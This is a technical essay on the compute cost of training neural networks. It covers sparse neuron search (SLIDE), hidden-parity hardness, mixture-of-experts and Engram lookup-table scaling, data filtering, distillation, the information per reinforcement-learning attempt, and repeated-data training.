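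They are difficult to keep up to date because, whenever training changes a unit's weights, the algorithm has to recompute that unit's response to all m examples. This increases a pass to about n^0.8 × m²d steps, which is less than the ordinary nmd only if n is greater than m⁵. With 1,000 examples, the layer would need over a quadrillion units before the method reduced the number of steps. The researchers also proved, again assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, that when n and m are similar, no data structure that tracks exactly which units fire can be much faster than this kind of brute force.

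The algorithms in this group so far go through the full dataset on every pass. *Efficient SGD Neural Network Training via Sublinear Activated Neuron Identification* (Qin, Song and Yang, 2023) adapts the geometric search to small batches and proves that the network learns a certain class of polynomial formulas. The width and the number of batches it needs both grow as one over the square of the permitted error. Halving the error therefore takes four times the units and four times the data, or about sixteen times the computation. This is the same fourth-power rule that Thompson and colleagues derived from statistics. The search reduces the computation only slightly, because its saving per batch is again n^(1/d).

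### SLIDE and what became of it

Approximate search avoids most of these problems. Chen and colleagues, at Rice University and Intel, built SLIDE, a training system that finds units by locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar lists of numbers in the same bucket. SLIDE stores every unit in buckets according to its weights. It then hashes each training example and looks in the matching buckets for a small set of units likely to respond strongly. It treats all the others as zero in the forward pass and skips them in the backward pass. If 5% of the units in each of two neighbouring layers are active, training on one example changes only 0.25% of the weights between them.

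Chen and colleagues tested SLIDE on recommendation data, with networks of hundreds of millions of parameters. Training with SLIDE took one hour on a 44-core processor, compared with 3.5 hours for the standard software, TensorFlow, on an Nvidia V100, then among the best AI chips. On the same 44-core processor, TensorFlow took over ten times as long as SLIDE. This second comparison is better evidence about the algorithm because it holds the hardware fixed, though part of the gap still reflects how well each program used the processor.

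No one had proved that SLIDE would always work. Hashing can miss a unit that matters, and Song and colleagues say that their own convergence proof fails at this point. SLIDE still trained the recommendation networks to the same accuracy, which suggests that practical training doesn't need exact search.

Memory access slows SLIDE down, because it uses a different, unpredictable set of weights for every example, and computers read numbers much faster when they are stored next to each other. In 2021 Daghaghi, Meisburger and colleagues, in *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs*, rearranged the weights in memory and used newer processor instructions that handle many numbers at once. This made training two to seven times faster on the same hardware, a gain about as large as SLIDE's original lead over the V100, without reducing the number of units any further. They also pointed out that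 GPUs and similar chips help only with large, dense blocks of arithmetic, which is the kind of arithmetic SLIDE removes.

Two of SLIDE's creators, Anshumali Shrivastava and Tharun Medini, founded ThirdAI to develop the approach. The company raised $6 million in its first funding round, according to the Houston news site InnovationMap. Developers of large language models stayed with GPUs and similar chips. SLIDE is also best suited to very wide layers, such as an output layer with one unit for every product in a shop, but most of a transformer's parameters are in layers only thousands of units wide.

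### When the data gives the answer but nobody can compute it

So far we have asked how little computation it takes to carry out a known training procedure. The deeper difficulty with some learning problems is that the examples contain enough information to determine the answer, but every known way of extracting it takes an enormous amount of computation.

The standard example is a hidden parity. Each data point is a row of zeros and ones, labeled 1 if the row has an odd number of ones in a secret set of positions and 0 if the number is even. If each row has four positions and the secret set is a pair, there are six possibilities: 12, 13, 14, 23, 24 and 34.

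| Example | Label | Pairs still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | 13, 14, 23, 24 |
| 1001 | 1 | 13, 24 |
| 1000 | 1 | 13 |

Three examples are enough, because each one rules out up to half of the remaining pairs. Now suppose the second label is wrongly recorded as 0. The learner keeps 14 and 23 instead, and the third example leaves only 14, which is the wrong answer even though it is consistent with all three labels.

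In a larger problem, extra examples can make up for wrong labels. Suppose the secret set could be any subset of 100 positions, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With 500 examples, the true set would match about 450 labels, while any other set would match about 250, as random guessing would. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, but the chance that even one of the wrong sets matches more than 410 labels is below one in 10¹⁸. So 500 examples are almost certainly enough to identify the secret set.

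Noise can make the answer much harder to find. Without noise, each example is an equation, and solving 100 equations for 100 unknowns takes about a million steps. With noise, the learner can pick 100 of the 500 examples at random, solve them as if they were all correct, and check the solution against the rest. About one pick in 140,000 contains no wrong labels, so this is still easy for a laptop. With 1,000 positions, ten times as many examples (5,000) are enough to determine the answer, but only about one pick in 10⁵¹ is free of errors, which makes the computation impossible in practice.

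Better algorithms exist, though all the known ones become impractical as the number of positions d grows. In 2000 Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found one that takes about 2^(d/log d) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. It also uses about that many examples, far more than are needed to determine the answer. The extra examples reduce the computation, because the algorithm can search for groups of them that cancel out in most positions. Something similar might partly explain why language models train on so much text. Chinchilla used 30 times as many tokens as the counting bound requires, and the surplus may make learning feasible for gradient descent, though nobody has shown this for text.

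The problem stays hard even when the secret set is small. If the set contains 10 of 1,000 positions, 2.6 × 10²³ sets are possible, and 500 noisy examples are again enough to tell them apart. Checking the sets one by one takes time that grows as d^k when the secret set contains k of d positions. In 2012 Gregory Valiant used fast matrix multiplication to reduce this to about d^(0.8k), which still grows very quickly with k.

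The reason is that a partly correct guess doesn't show the learner that it is getting closer. A guess that gets nine of the ten positions right matches half the labels, the same as a guess that gets none right. This undermines one of the four premises of the argument for N log N training, the premise that a learner can find the parameters to change without examining all of them.

It also shows that training can take far more or far less computation than the product of model size and data size. A network with 10,000 parameters can compute the parity of 10 inputs out of 1,000. With 500 examples, the product is 5 million, but every known algorithm needs far more steps than that to find the 10 inputs from noisy labels. A table of word counts learns with far less computation than the product. Most of what a language model learns seems to be easier to learn than parity. Recognising one relevant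 word usually improves a prediction a little, so gradient descent can improve the model gradually.

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) uses small hidden parities to study how networks trade one resource for another. It starts from a lower bound on the resources that gradient-based training needs. A network can succeed with few examples if it is wide enough, trains for long enough or gets lucky with its random starting weights, but it fails if it is short of all four.

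Experiments by Edelman and colleagues confirmed that wider networks can learn from fewer examples, especially if each unit starts out connected to only a few inputs. Width then works as a parallel search. If the secret set is 3 of 50 positions, there are 19,600 possible sets, so among 19,600 units that each start with three random inputs, on average one has exactly the right ones. That unit can learn the parity from relatively little data. On real tables of data, wide networks with sparse starting connections sometimes beat well-tuned random forests, a strong standard method for such data. The extra width reduces the number of examples needed, but not necessarily the computation, since a dense network has to run each example through all the units, including those that started with the wrong inputs.

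## Models that use only some of their parameters for each token

Most of a transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward networks. Each layer has one, which processes every token separately after attention has brought in information from earlier tokens. A mixture-of-experts model replaces most of these networks with many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few experts on each token. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, call this the standard design for the most advanced models. Each expert is a solid block of parameters, unlike the scattered units that SLIDE picked out, so a chip can apply it to many tokens at once.

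### One layer, step by step

Each mixture-of-experts layer has a router, which stores one list of numbers per expert. A token reaches the layer as a list of the same length. For each expert, the router multiplies the token's list by the expert's list entry by entry, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and only the two with the highest scores run. Their shares of those two scores' total are 0.6 and 0.4, so the layer multiplies their outputs by those numbers and adds the results.

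In the backward pass, only the first and third experts receive gradients from this token. The router also receives gradients, because shifting weight from one of these experts to the other would change the loss.

Without some correction, an expert that starts out slightly better runs more often, gets more training and scores even higher, while others learn almost nothing. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) describes a common remedy. Each expert has a bias, which goes up after every training step if the expert processed too few tokens and down if it processed too many. The router adds the bias when it picks experts but not when it weights their outputs. Sarkar and colleagues also add random noise to the selection so that experts just below the cutoff sometimes run. The router needs this trial and error because the gradients carry no information about experts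 that did not run. Each of these layers in their models also has one shared expert that runs on every token.

The parameters that process a given token are the active parameters. They include attention, the shared expert and the experts the router picked. Training compute is then

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × D.

Mistral Large 3, for example, has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). Training it takes 6 × 41 billion, or 246 billion FLOP per token. That is 41% less than for Chinchilla, though Mistral Large 3 has nearly ten times as many parameters. A dense model of the same total size would take 4 trillion FLOP per token, about 16 times as much as Mistral Large 3.

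### Why the full size overstates the model

Mistral Large 3 is worse than a dense model with 675 billion parameters would be after training on the same data, because it uses only 6% of its parameters to predict each token and each expert learns only from the tokens the router sends to it.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested the smallest possible experts in tiny models of 85 million parameters. The mixture-of-experts model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss in nats) of 33.9, compared with 34.5 for a dense model with the same compute per token and 29.4 for a dense model with the same total number of parameters. Measured by loss, the inactive parameters closed only about a tenth of the gap between the two dense models. The larger dense model used 93 times as much feed-forward computation per token.

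Bigger models with ordinary experts do much better, but they still have a higher loss than dense models of the same total size. Under Sarkar and colleagues' scaling law, the difference is about 0.08 nats for a model that uses only 6% of its parameters for each token, even if both models are enormous and have unlimited data. That is about half of Chinchilla's reducible loss. The figure is uncertain because most of their models used less than 30% of their parameters per token, so the comparison with a dense model is an extrapolation.

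The comparison changes if the two models get the same compute instead of the same data, because the dense model can then process only a sixteenth as many tokens. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a mixture-of-experts model can beat a dense model with the same total number of parameters.

### How much compute experts save

In 2022 Clark and colleagues trained dense and mixture-of-experts models of many sizes on a fixed amount of data and concluded that the saving from using experts disappears above a certain model size. Tian, Chen and colleagues think the fixed dataset explains this result (*Towards Greater Leverage*, 2025). Mixture-of-experts models learn more slowly at first and need more tokens, so the larger ones in Clark's study were probably undertrained.

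Tian and colleagues at Ant Group trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, and increased the data along with the compute. They measured how many times more compute a dense model needs to match a sparse model's loss. This ratio grew with the compute budget at every level of sparsity they tested. It also grew as they added experts without changing how many ran on each token. At every budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the sparsest design, which ran 0.8% of its experts on each token, had the lowest loss.

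Their fitted formula predicts a ratio of about 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that runs 3.1% of its experts. They tested this on one larger pair of models, a sparse one with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and a dense one with 6.1 billion, each trained on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses differed by about 0.01 nats, and the sparse model averaged 45.5 across many benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense one. Since both processed the same data, the sevenfold saving in compute is the ratio of their active parameters. Both also processed far more tokens per active parameter than is compute-optimal, so the ratio might be different for the dense and sparse models that reach that quality with the least compute.

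The advantage grows slowly with compute. In the fitted formula, each tenfold increase in compute raises it by about a quarter, so it would be 4.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 7 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁶. The last figure is an extrapolation to 300,000 times the largest budget in the main experiments. Adding experts also has diminishing returns. At 10²² FLOP, running 0.8% of the experts instead of 3.1% raises the predicted advantage from 7 to 11, and adding more experts never raises it above about 14.

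Others have reported much larger savings. In 2024 Krajewski and colleagues divided experts into smaller ones and found that the loss kept falling as the experts got smaller. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the saving in that study at 20 times at only 10²⁰ FLOP. Tian and colleagues point out that Krajewski's team ran one expert in 64, instead of one in 32, and used the same training settings for every model. By Tian and colleagues' formula, the sparser design would raise the saving at 10²⁰ FLOP only from 4.6 to 5.5 times.

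The training settings may therefore matter more. In 1,800 further runs by the same Ant Group team, *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) found that the best learning rate and batch size change with sparsity, so using the same settings for every design can favour one over another. This criticism also applies to the 2025 study, though less strongly, because Tian and colleagues had checked their settings only for models that run between 4.7% and 10.9% of their experts. Both groups found that the advantage grows with compute, and only the study with fixed data found the opposite. The direction of the trend is therefore fairly well established, but its size is not.

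### When a lower loss is not enough

A sparse model and a dense model with the same loss can have different abilities. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that extra experts help with memorisation, while reasoning depends more on computation per token. Models that ran more experts per token reasoned better even when their training loss was the same. Tian and colleagues' pair of models gives mixed evidence. The sparse model scored 35.7 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the dense one scored 48.0, but the sparse model did better on the MATH benchmark, 29.8 to 23.7.

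*Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) found a similar divergence with "null" experts, which do nothing, so that some tokens use fewer parameters than others. With average compute held constant, training loss kept falling as the share of null experts rose, but benchmark scores were best when about half of the experts chosen for tokens were null.

### Costs that FLOP leave out

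Inactive parameters require no arithmetic, but the chips still have to store them. *X-MoD* (2026) compared three models that each take 9 billion FLOP per token. The dense one, with 0.9 billion parameters, needed 32 gigabytes of memory on each chip and processed 41,000 tokens per second. A mixture-of-experts model with 4.5 billion parameters needed 55 gigabytes and processed 27,000. One with 8.5 billion needed 72 gigabytes and processed 23,000. At those speeds, a sevenfold reduction in FLOP would reduce chip time only four- or fivefold.

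Communication between chips takes much of the extra time. A large model's experts are on different chips, so each layer with experts has to send tokens to the right chips and bring the results back. If one expert gets too many tokens, the others wait for it. Small experts also use a chip inefficiently, because each one processes only a small batch. Sarkar and colleagues estimated that on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, the sparsest design in their comparison takes 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse, and the design with the smallest experts takes 2.7 times as long as the one with the largest.

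These delays change which model is best. Sarkar and colleagues fitted a scaling law to about 150 training runs of models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters and 79 billion in total. When they limited only the FLOP, the sparsest model in the tested range was always best, as in the Ant Group study. They then combined the law with estimates of how fast the hardware runs each design, to find which design reaches the lowest loss in a given number of days on a given cluster. The best share of active parameters was now between 3.7% and 8.5%, with no clear trend as the cluster or the training time grew.

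For 256 chips and 20 days, the best design had 14.5 billion active parameters out of about 330 billion and would use only 12.4% of the chips' peak speed. A less sparse design would do 58% more arithmetic in that time but end with a higher loss. So the lower hardware efficiency reduces the benefit of sparsity without cancelling it. However, this calculation extrapolates to about 150 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the law.

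Sarkar and colleagues also trained four of their candidates. A model with 5.6 billion active parameters out of 126 billion performed best per FLOP for most of the training. Towards the end, one with 8.5 billion active parameters out of 250 billion moved ahead per unit of chip time. The gap was close to the noise in the curves, so the result only weakly supports the method.

Mixture-of-experts models also need more data than dense ones. With a budget of 10²² FLOP, the optimal amount under the formulas from Tian and colleagues is about 320 billion tokens for a mixture-of-experts model and 180 billion for a dense one. The mixture-of-experts model uses 44% less compute per token. Each expert is trained on only a fraction of the tokens, and adding experts without adding data makes that fraction smaller. In Tian and colleagues' 17.5-billion-parameter model, the router sends each token to 12 of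 384 experts, so the average expert was trained on 31 billion of the trillion tokens.

The training savings may not carry over to running the model. *The qs Inequality* (2026) found that communication and memory traffic can cancel the savings when a model serves many users at once. It suggests training with experts and then transferring the result to a dense model. For a single user, the sparse model can be faster because the chip reads fewer parameters from memory.

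### Retrieving a few entries from a huge table

A router scores every expert, which adds little computation because there are only hundreds of experts and each is large. In the Ant Group model, scoring an expert takes about a thousandth as much arithmetic as running it. If the experts were single entries in a table of millions, scoring them all would take as much arithmetic as using them all.

A memory layer stores a table of entries, each made up of a key and a value, both lists of trainable numbers. The layer turns the current token into a query, finds the few keys most similar to it and outputs a weighted average of their values. Only the chosen values receive gradients. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) made the search fast by building each key from two halves, so 1,000 first halves and 1,000 second halves give a million keys. The layer compares each half of the query with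 the corresponding set, keeps the best few from both sets and checks only their combinations. This always finds the best keys, and it takes 2,000 half-length comparisons instead of a million full ones. A 12-layer transformer with one such memory outperformed an ordinary 24-layer one and ran twice as fast. Meta's *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) replaced feed-forward networks with tables of several million entries.

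The search still takes work that grows with the square root of the number of entries. DeepSeek's Engram, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in January 2026, needs no search because it computes addresses directly from the text, as the old tables of word counts did. It takes the last two tokens and the last three, after merging variants such as capitalised and lower-case forms, and applies eight hash functions to each group. This gives 16 addresses in a very large table of trainable numbers, and the number of addresses stays the same however long the table is. The network combines the 16 entries and multiplies the result by a gate between 0 and 1, which depends on the wider context. If the entries don't fit that context, because a phrase has two meanings or two phrases share an address, the gate can be close to 0. The transformer around the table can also generalise, which a table of counts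 can't do.

Cheng and colleagues tested how much of a model should be a table by fixing the total and active parameters and varying the split of the inactive ones between experts and table entries. The loss was lowest with 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters in the table. At 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, this reduced the loss from 1.725 to 1.711 nats. With much more in the table, the model had too few experts and got worse, so the researchers concluded that memory can't replace computation.

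They then trained four larger models on 262 billion tokens each, all with 3.8 billion active parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters in the table | Validation loss (nats) | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4.1 billion | none | 1.768 | 48.6 | 42.8 | 33.0 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.7 billion | none | 1.634 | 57.4 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Experts and Engram | 26.7 billion | 5.7 billion | 1.622 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 50.7 |
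| Experts and larger Engram | 39.5 billion | 18.5 billion | 1.610 | 60.6 | 57.5 | 51.8 |

Replacing a dense model with one that uses experts lowered the loss by 0.134 nats, and replacing some of the experts with a table lowered it by another 0.012. The table saved about 8% of the compute, since the model with the table took 46,000 steps to reach the training loss that the model without it reached after 50,000.

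The table holds mostly names, set phrases and facts attached to them. The gate opens at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in a trained model, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on tests of factual knowledge, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. These results exaggerate how much the facts depend on the table, because the network was never trained without it.

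Surprisingly, adding the table helped more on the reasoning tasks in BBH than on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. This is probably because an ordinary transformer spends several layers working out what a familiar name refers to. In an example Cheng and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, a model needed six layers to get from "Wales" to "Diana, Princess of Wales". A table frees the early layers for other work. The fifth layer of the Engram model was most similar to roughly the twelfth layer of the model without a table.

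Tables can also be kept in cheaper memory more easily than experts can. A router can choose experts only once the token reaches its layer, but Engram's addresses depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the entries in advance. In a speed test by Cheng and colleagues, keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in a server's ordinary memory slowed text generation by at most 2.8%. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes sharing such a table among machines for the same reason. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) reports that similar tables of short phrases have a larger advantage over adding experts in wider models, but give diminishing returns in deeper ones.

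### Do active parameters still have to grow?

These systems show that a model can predict a token well without using all its parameters, which is one of the four premises of the argument for N log N training. The best designs use 4% to 9% of their parameters for each token. But training compute can grow as N log N instead of N² only if the number of active parameters stays almost constant as models grow, and the evidence is against that.

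Tian and colleagues found that the best amount of computation per token in a mixture-of-experts model grows as C^0.51, where C is training compute. Training compute therefore grows as about the square of the active size, as it does for dense models. If the share of parameters used for each token is fixed, the scaling law from Sarkar and colleagues implies that the best active size grows faster, between C^0.55 and C^0.66. In their hardware calculations, the best number of active parameters stayed near 14 or 15 billion when the training time changed, but reached 58 billion on the largest cluster. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical study, also recommends increasing data and active parameters together.

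Experts mainly reduce the constant factor in training compute. Because their advantage grows slowly with compute, they also lower the exponent slightly. According to the Ant Group formula, if a dense model's compute grows as N², a mixture-of-experts model that matches its performance needs compute that grows as about N^1.8. If the trend continues, that would save a lot of compute at large scale, but the growth is still much closer to quadratic than to linear.

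Lookup tables are the best candidate for adding parameters without adding FLOP. Cheng and colleagues enlarged a table about 40-fold, to 10 million slots, while the rest of the model stayed at 568 million active parameters, and the loss fell steadily. The gains are small, however. Between the two larger Engram models in the table above, each doubling of the lookup table lowered the loss by about 0.007 nats. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, doubling a dense model of 3.8 billion parameters lowers it by about 0.05 nats. The lookup table would therefore have to grow roughly a hundredfold to lower the loss as much as doubling the dense model does. The comparison is rough because the two figures are for different text, and because Cheng and colleagues think the largest table needed more training.

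## Learning more from each data point

Sparse models shrink the product of parameters and tokens by using fewer parameters for each token. Training on fewer tokens would shrink it too, so a method that reached the same loss with a tenth of the tokens would take a tenth of the compute. As with sparsity, though, compute would grow more slowly than the square of model size only if the saving increased with scale.

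Some methods that researchers call data-efficient need much less text but go through it hundreds of times. They raise D, which includes repeats.

### Choosing which text to train on

Suppose a learner has to find a cutoff between 0 and 1, and each example is a number labelled as above or below the cutoff. A thousand random examples narrow the cutoff to a gap about 1/500 wide, and halving that gap takes another thousand. If the learner could choose each number, it would pick the middle of the remaining range every time, and ten examples would narrow the gap to 1/1,024. Even with the original 1,000 random examples, it could keep only the nearest one on each side of the cutoff without losing any information about where the cutoff is.

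*Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) claims that pruning a dataset in a similar way can beat power-law scaling in neural networks. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, halving the token penalty takes 6.7 times as many tokens. Developers might get the same improvement from far fewer if they could pick out the text that a model has most to learn from. But it is hard to know which text to keep. In the example, we can identify the two useful numbers only once we have all the labels.

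Scoring the text also takes compute, about 2 FLOP per token for each parameter of the scoring model. A scoring model with 100 million parameters that keeps one token in ten uses 2 billion FLOP per kept token, under 1% of the compute it took to train Chinchilla on one token. If the scoring model had N parameters, as many as the model being trained, it would use 20N FLOP per kept token, over three times the 6N that training takes.

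Developers use simple rules and small classifiers to filter web text, which usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets, choosing the tokens either at random or with a filter. The models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common tasks. Both sets had the same number of tokens, so the improvement took no extra training compute.

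### When the best filter is no filter

The benefit of filtering training data seems to disappear with enough compute. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and applied five standard filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, repeating the data for as long as it helped, and compared the lowest losses. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version.

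Their explanation is that bad text competes with good text for space in a small model, while a large model can handle the two in separate parts. They proved this for a simple linear network. In another test, they added documents with the words in random order. These made small models worse, but most of the additions improved a 330-million-parameter model that had enough training. Scrambled text still shows which words tend to appear together, such as "France" and "Paris".

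The compute needed to reach this point grows quickly with the amount of text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. With a pool of 10 billion tokens, it needed about ten passes. By the 6ND rule, a pool 15 times as large took 150 times the compute. For a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times the estimate they use for the largest current training run. This extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in text and compares unfiltered text with text from only one filter.

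Forethought cites the paper as an example of an improvement that may give little benefit at the frontier, which goes further than the evidence because the predicted crossover is still far off. When compute is scarce, a developer can process only part of the available text, and Mohri and colleagues themselves expect filtering to remain important. But a compute saving that shrinks with scale can't make training subquadratic.

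### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

The next token in a text is only one of the tokens that could have come next. After "the vet examined the", a text may continue with "cat" although "dog" was almost as likely. A learner that sees only samples needs roughly 2,400 of them to learn that "cat" has a probability of 0.4, to within about 0.01. A teacher model that has already learned the probabilities can supply those of all tokens at once. Training a student model on the teacher's outputs is called distillation.

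Suppose the student gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.3 each, and the teacher gives them 0.4 and 0.35. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for every other token. If that token is "cat", the update raises the probability of "cat" and lowers that of "dog", although both should rise. Using the teacher's probabilities as targets raises both. Over many samples, ordinary training pushes in the same direction on average, but the teacher's probabilities remove the noise from individual samples. The limit of about 3 bits per token doesn't apply, because these probabilities summarise what the teacher learned from many earlier examples.

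Developers often mix the two targets. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, give the actual token a weight of 55% and the teacher's probabilities 45%. They cite earlier work that found the teacher's probabilities help in two ways. The probabilities of the wrong answers show which tokens are similar, and the teacher's confidence in the right answer changes how much weight each example gets.

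Running the teacher also takes compute. If it has ten times the student's N parameters, it uses 20N FLOP per token, which raises the total from 6N to 26N. The student then has to learn from fewer than a quarter as many tokens for distillation to save compute, unless the developer can store and reuse the teacher's outputs.

Counting only the student's FLOP understates the compute distillation takes, because someone also had to train the teacher. Training a 7-billion-parameter student on 20 tokens per parameter takes 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training a teacher like Chinchilla takes 100 times as much. A developer who wanted only that one student would use far more compute by training such a teacher first, even if distillation reduced the student's own training to nothing. Distillation makes sense when the teacher already exists or will train many students. *Distillation Scaling Laws* gives a formula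 for dividing a compute budget between the teacher and the student.

A teacher can help even if it has seen nothing the student hasn't. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, had this teacher generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and generated text. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43 nats, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of this size. Since the teacher added no information about the world, ordinary training had evidently failed to extract everything in the text, and more computation extracted some of the rest.

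They also used eight such models together as a teacher. Together, the eight reached a loss of 3.32. A single student model reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the teacher's improvement over the best ordinary model. Running the student takes an eighth as much compute as running all eight teachers, but training the teachers took at least eight times as much as training one model.

### At most one bit per attempt

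In reinforcement learning, a model may generate thousands of tokens before a checker marks its answer right or wrong. If it succeeds with probability p, the mark gives it on average

−p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The outcome of an attempt carries, on average, 1 bit of information when success and failure are equally likely, 0.47 bits when the model succeeds one time in ten, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds one time in a hundred.

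Ord compares this with next-token training. He notes that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote chains of up to 32,000 tokens, and he takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum for a long attempt. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses a million tokens. The table applies his comparison to a dense model of Chinchilla's size, at 420 billion FLOP per token.

| Source of information | Bits | Tokens | Bits per 10¹⁵ FLOP |
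|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training, Ord's upper limit | 3 | 1 | 7,100 |
| Next-token training, absorbed information from the published Chinchilla law | 0.09 | 1 | 210 |
| Pass or fail on a 10,000-token attempt, upper limit | 1 | 10,000 | 0.24 |
| Pass or fail on a million-token attempt, upper limit | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0024 |

At the upper limits, next-token training provides 30,000 times as much information per FLOP as the shorter reinforcement learning attempts, and 3 million times as much as the longer ones. If we replace the upper limit for next-token training with the estimate of what Chinchilla absorbed, the ratios fall to about 900 and 90,000. These lower ratios may understate the gap, because they assume that a model absorbs the whole bit from each reinforcement learning attempt.

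The gap's significance is less clear, because bits don't measure usefulness. Ord points out that much text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is worth very little, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task. One bit can also improve a model a lot if the model already produces good solutions some of the time, because it then only has to learn which of its existing behaviors to strengthen. Graders can give more than 1 bit by awarding partial credit, but Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of a finely graded score.

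Reinforcement learning has greatly improved models' mathematics and programming. Ord guesses that its low information rate limits how broadly models learn, so they improve at the tasks they practise but gain fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. The calculation doesn't test this hypothesis.

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an attempt and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities at every position, so the student gets feedback on each token instead of a single score at the end. But this needs a teacher that is already good at the task.

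### Using more compute to save data

Text is becoming scarcer relative to compute. According to Kim and colleagues, each year the stock of web text grows by about 3%, while the compute developers use for pretraining (the initial training on text) grows fourfold. The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which up to four passes were almost as good as new text, but the gains fell off rapidly after that.

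Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, put this into the Chinchilla formula. With U new tokens and R repeated ones, the token penalty becomes

B/(U + ηR)^β,

where η, between 0 and 1, is the value of a repeated token relative to a new one. It takes 6N FLOP to train on either kind of token, so repetition can replace missing text but can't reduce the compute needed for a given loss.

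Qin and colleagues fitted η to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that it falls as models and datasets grow. For their largest model at 20 tokens per parameter, four passes over the same text help about as much as one pass over 3.1 times as much new text. However many times the text is repeated, the repeats help no more than adding about four times as much new text. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's size, that limit falls to 0.6 times. Paraphrases of the text helped small models more than exact repeats did. Qin and colleagues cite other studies in which rephrased text made training three to ten times faster, but their formula, when extrapolated, predicts little benefit above 7 billion parameters. They also don't count the compute needed to write the paraphrases.

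Training on the same text too many times makes a model worse, because it starts to memorise the text. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by strengthening weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training. The best setting was up to 30 times the usual one. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which cancels some of the models' errors. The best group they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, needed 3.75 times less data than standard training. Their headline figure of 5.17 times less data is an extrapolation from smaller experiments to infinitely many models of infinite size.

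Mandal and colleagues trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens. In each run they repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, saved a copy of the model at every low point, and used the last copy as a teacher for the next. After 256 passes in total, a weighted average of 128 copies matched what a reference method achieved with about 1.2 billion tokens, twelve times as much data. Part of this gain comes from a weak reference, since a single ordinary pass with their own model already matched the reference on about 230 million tokens.

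The table compares the two experiments with runs that use more text.

| Run | Distinct tokens | Tokens processed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, five 1.4-billion-parameter models, 16 passes each | 200 million | 16 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| One 1.4-billion-parameter model, four passes over 3.75 times the text | 750 million | 3 billion | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Mandal and colleagues, 1.8-billion-parameter model, 256 passes | 100 million | 25.6 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
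| The same size of model, one pass over 12 times the text | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The second and fourth rows are illustrations, because the runs that set the two standards may have used other model sizes or numbers of passes. If the sizes and passes assumed there are right, the first experiment used about a quarter as much data and five times as much compute as its standard, and the second used a twelfth as much data and 21 times as much compute. The figure for Mandal and colleagues is too low, because their model sends each token through ten of its 30 layers five times, which more than doubles the arithmetic, and the teacher adds more. With plentiful text, the compute that Kim and colleagues used on 200 million tokens could have trained a model of a billion parameters on 21 billion tokens.

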